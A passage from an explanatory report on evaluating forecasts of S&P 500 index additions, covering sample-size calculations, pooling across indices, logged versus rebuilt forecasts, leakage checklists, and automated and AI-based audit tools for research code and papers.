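The same differences show how many quarters of new forecasts a researcher would need. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain at the usual 5% significance level, the number is roughly

7.85 × (s ÷ g)²,

where g is the average gain in hits per quarter and s is the standard deviation of the gain from quarter to quarter. In the example, s is 1.4. With 21 additions a year:

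| True gain in recall | Extra hits a year | Quarters needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 1 | 223 | 56 |
| 10 percentage points | 2 | 56 | 14 |
| 20 percentage points | 4 | 14 | 3.5 |

If disagreements within a quarter were unrelated, s would be lower and a 10-point gain would take about eight years to detect. The provider could still change its rules several times in that period. A live test of S&P 500 additions can therefore confirm a large improvement over rule replication within a few years, but not a modest one.

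### Ways to get more events

Researchers can shorten the wait by pooling several indices. The scorecard in ORTEX's *See the forced trades before they're announced* covers 72 changes to the S&P 500, 674 to the STOXX Europe 600 and 4,362 to the Russell 2000. Pooling assumes that the predictors work the same way in every index, once the researcher measures each company's size against that index's own threshold. ORTEX's results cast doubt on this, because its addition calls were much less accurate for the S&P 500 than for some other indices. Indices from the same provider, such as the S&P MidCap 400, are a more natural match for the S&P 500. However, a company's promotion from one index to another can appear as two events. ORTEX's *Index Rebalance*, a guide to its data service, records a move from the FTSE 250 to the FTSE 100 as a deletion from the first and an addition to the second.

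A longer history can protect against patterns that hold only for a few years, but using one assumes that the committee has kept choosing in much the same way. Preston notes that every quarterly rebalance from June 2022 to March 2025, 12 in a row, brought additions and deletions. The June 2025 rebalance then brought none, which surprised many investors. Someone who had looked back to 1995 would have seen many years with no changes at any quarterly rebalance.

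Partial pooling is a compromise between using one index and treating them all alike. In a hierarchical model, each index has its own weight for a predictor, but the model pulls that weight towards the average for all the indices. The share that comes from the index's own data is

τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²),

where τ is how much the true weights typically differ between indices and σ is the standard error of the index's own estimate. Suppose the S&P 500 data alone give company size a weight of 1.2 with a standard error of 0.4, the average over all indices is 0.6, and τ is 0.3. The S&P 500's own share is 0.09 ÷ 0.25, or 36%, and the combined weight is 0.82. With more S&P 500 events, σ would shrink and the weight would move back towards 1.2.

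This assumes the researcher has no reason to expect the S&P 500 to differ from the others in a particular direction. A committee's discretion is such a reason, so the model should at least distinguish committee-run indices from those that follow a ranking. τ is also hard to estimate from only a handful of indices.

The researcher could also forecast each company's size rank at the next decision time and then apply the index rules to the forecast. Every candidate has a rank, so each quarter provides 300 outcomes instead of about five, although these are far from independent because share prices move together. In an illustration on ORTEX's sales page, a company needs its share price to rise 9.4% by the cut-off date to enter the FTSE 100, and ORTEX puts its chance of entry at 31%.

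A rank forecast is enough only if rank decides membership. It nearly does for the FTSE 100, but the S&P 500's committee can pass over 27 eligible companies at once. For the S&P 500, a rank forecast can help predict which companies will be eligible, but predicting which of them the committee will choose still requires learning from past additions.

### Rebuilt forecasts and logged forecasts

The 40-quarter test uses rebuilt forecasts, which a researcher produces today from data that were public at the time. ORTEX's scorecard is a commercial example.

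Rebuilding past forecasts lets a researcher test ten years of them in an afternoon. But whoever designs the method already knows how the market and the index developed. Even with perfect data, they may have dropped a rule because it failed in 2020. ORTEX doesn't say on its page how much of its method it settled before the index reviews it scores.

The scorecard also covers only scheduled reviews, but the S&P 500 makes many of its changes between them. Zincone retrieved 338 additions and deletions for the index from 2018 to 2025, or about 42 a year. At that rate, the index would have had over 150 between the start of 2023 and the autumn of 2026. ORTEX's record for that period has 72, so it probably leaves out many changes caused by takeovers, which Preston says are often outside the committee's control.

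A logged forecast is one that the forecaster saves before the announcement, in a form that nobody can alter later. One way is to publish a hash, a short code calculated from the file, which would no longer match if anyone changed a name on the list. Logging rules out revised data, hindsight in the list of candidates and a language model's memory of the result. It doesn't prevent a forecaster from logging 20 lists and publicising the best, so the log has to show every list.

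ORTEX sends its forecasts to clients daily before the market opens, with a probability for each company. A client who kept those forecasts could score them against later announcements without relying on the rebuilt record. The client could also check ORTEX's statement that about three in ten of its 30% forecasts come true.

### Checklists

Kapoor and Narayanan proposed model info sheets, forms for detecting leakage that require a researcher to argue that the test data played no part in training, that every predictor is legitimate, and that the test data represent the cases the study is about. To make the third argument for the S&P 500 test, a researcher would have to explain why the 300 largest non-members are the right candidates.

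Kapoor and Narayanan found that readers could not have spotted the errors in the four faulty civil-war studies from the papers alone, but that an info sheet would have exposed the errors in all four. This is encouraging but weak evidence for info sheets, because they filled in the sheets after finding the errors. A researcher who doesn't realise that a predictor leaks may write a confident justification for it, which could wrongly reassure reviewers.

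*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) offers a broader checklist of 32 questions in eight groups, which 19 researchers agreed on. Besides leakage, it covers the number of events, missing data for each outcome, the choice of baselines and the uncertainty of the scores. *Science Advances* published it in 2024.

The best evidence that such lists change behaviour comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About half the papers submitted in 2018 came with code and data. After the organisers introduced a checklist in 2019, more than 75% did. Other things may have changed between the two years, and sharing code doesn't guarantee that it is correct or even that it runs. The editors of one journal issue, for example, spent 13 months trying to reproduce the results of 12 papers and succeeded with seven.

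Kapoor and colleagues designed REFORMS for scientific claims and exclude forecasts that a company makes for its own use. They write that checking whether such forecasts come true is a better test than a checklist.

### Audit tools

A program can check some rules automatically. Chan and Lee's QuantCortex uses an "evaluation contract", a set of rules for when a simulated portfolio can trade, what its cash earns and what its trades cost. The program stops if, for example, a predictor was not yet available at the decision time. Chan and Lee also changed the prices from after a cut-off date and confirmed that the portfolio chosen on that date stayed the same.

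They then deliberately broke the timing rule by crediting each new portfolio with returns from before it could have traded. This cut the average annual return of a strategy that buys recent losers by about seven percentage points, because the returns now included the losses that had triggered its purchases. The error also changed how the strategies ranked. A test with a disappointing score may therefore still have leaks.

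Chan and Lee give no detection rate for QuantCortex, since they did not run it on a collection of faulty programs. In one strategy they audited, a rounding error could give a fund a large share of the portfolio when its score should have been zero. Rules about timing and accounting don't cover this kind of error.

In *scicode-lint*, Samsonau (2026) measured how well a tool that uses a small language model detects 66 kinds of error in research code. On notebooks that people had checked by hand, the tool found every case in which the programmer had prepared training and test data together, and 65% of its warnings of this kind were right. It found only 18% of the cases in which a test set was used repeatedly, and none in which training and test rows overlapped.

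The tool is better at detecting the errors that matter less to an index forecaster. Rescaling all the data together usually changes a score very little, while choosing a model by its test score or creating artificial examples of joining companies before splitting the data can change it a lot. A clean report from the tool would therefore be weak evidence that the more harmful errors are absent.

Large language models can also review the paper. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), every model tested detected an improper data split in a gesture-recognition study. But the test covered only one paper, and its flaw was visible in the text, whereas the flaws in the civil-war studies were not.

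In a larger test, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), researchers planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers and gave the copies to AI reviewers. The best system on the machine-learning papers found 81% of their errors, and a different system did best on the astrophysics papers, finding 71%. Two small models trained for reviewing found less than 3% in either field. Most systems had a false-alarm rate below 10%. The planted errors were ones a reviewer could locate in the text, such as wrong numbers, faulty equations and misquoted sources, so the results may not apply to leaks in code or data.

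An index forecaster could test an audit in the same way. They could add post-announcement trading volume to one copy of the project, create artificial joiners before splitting the data in another, and leave a third unchanged. The auditor would receive the code and data for all three without being told which is which, and should find both errors and pass the clean copy.
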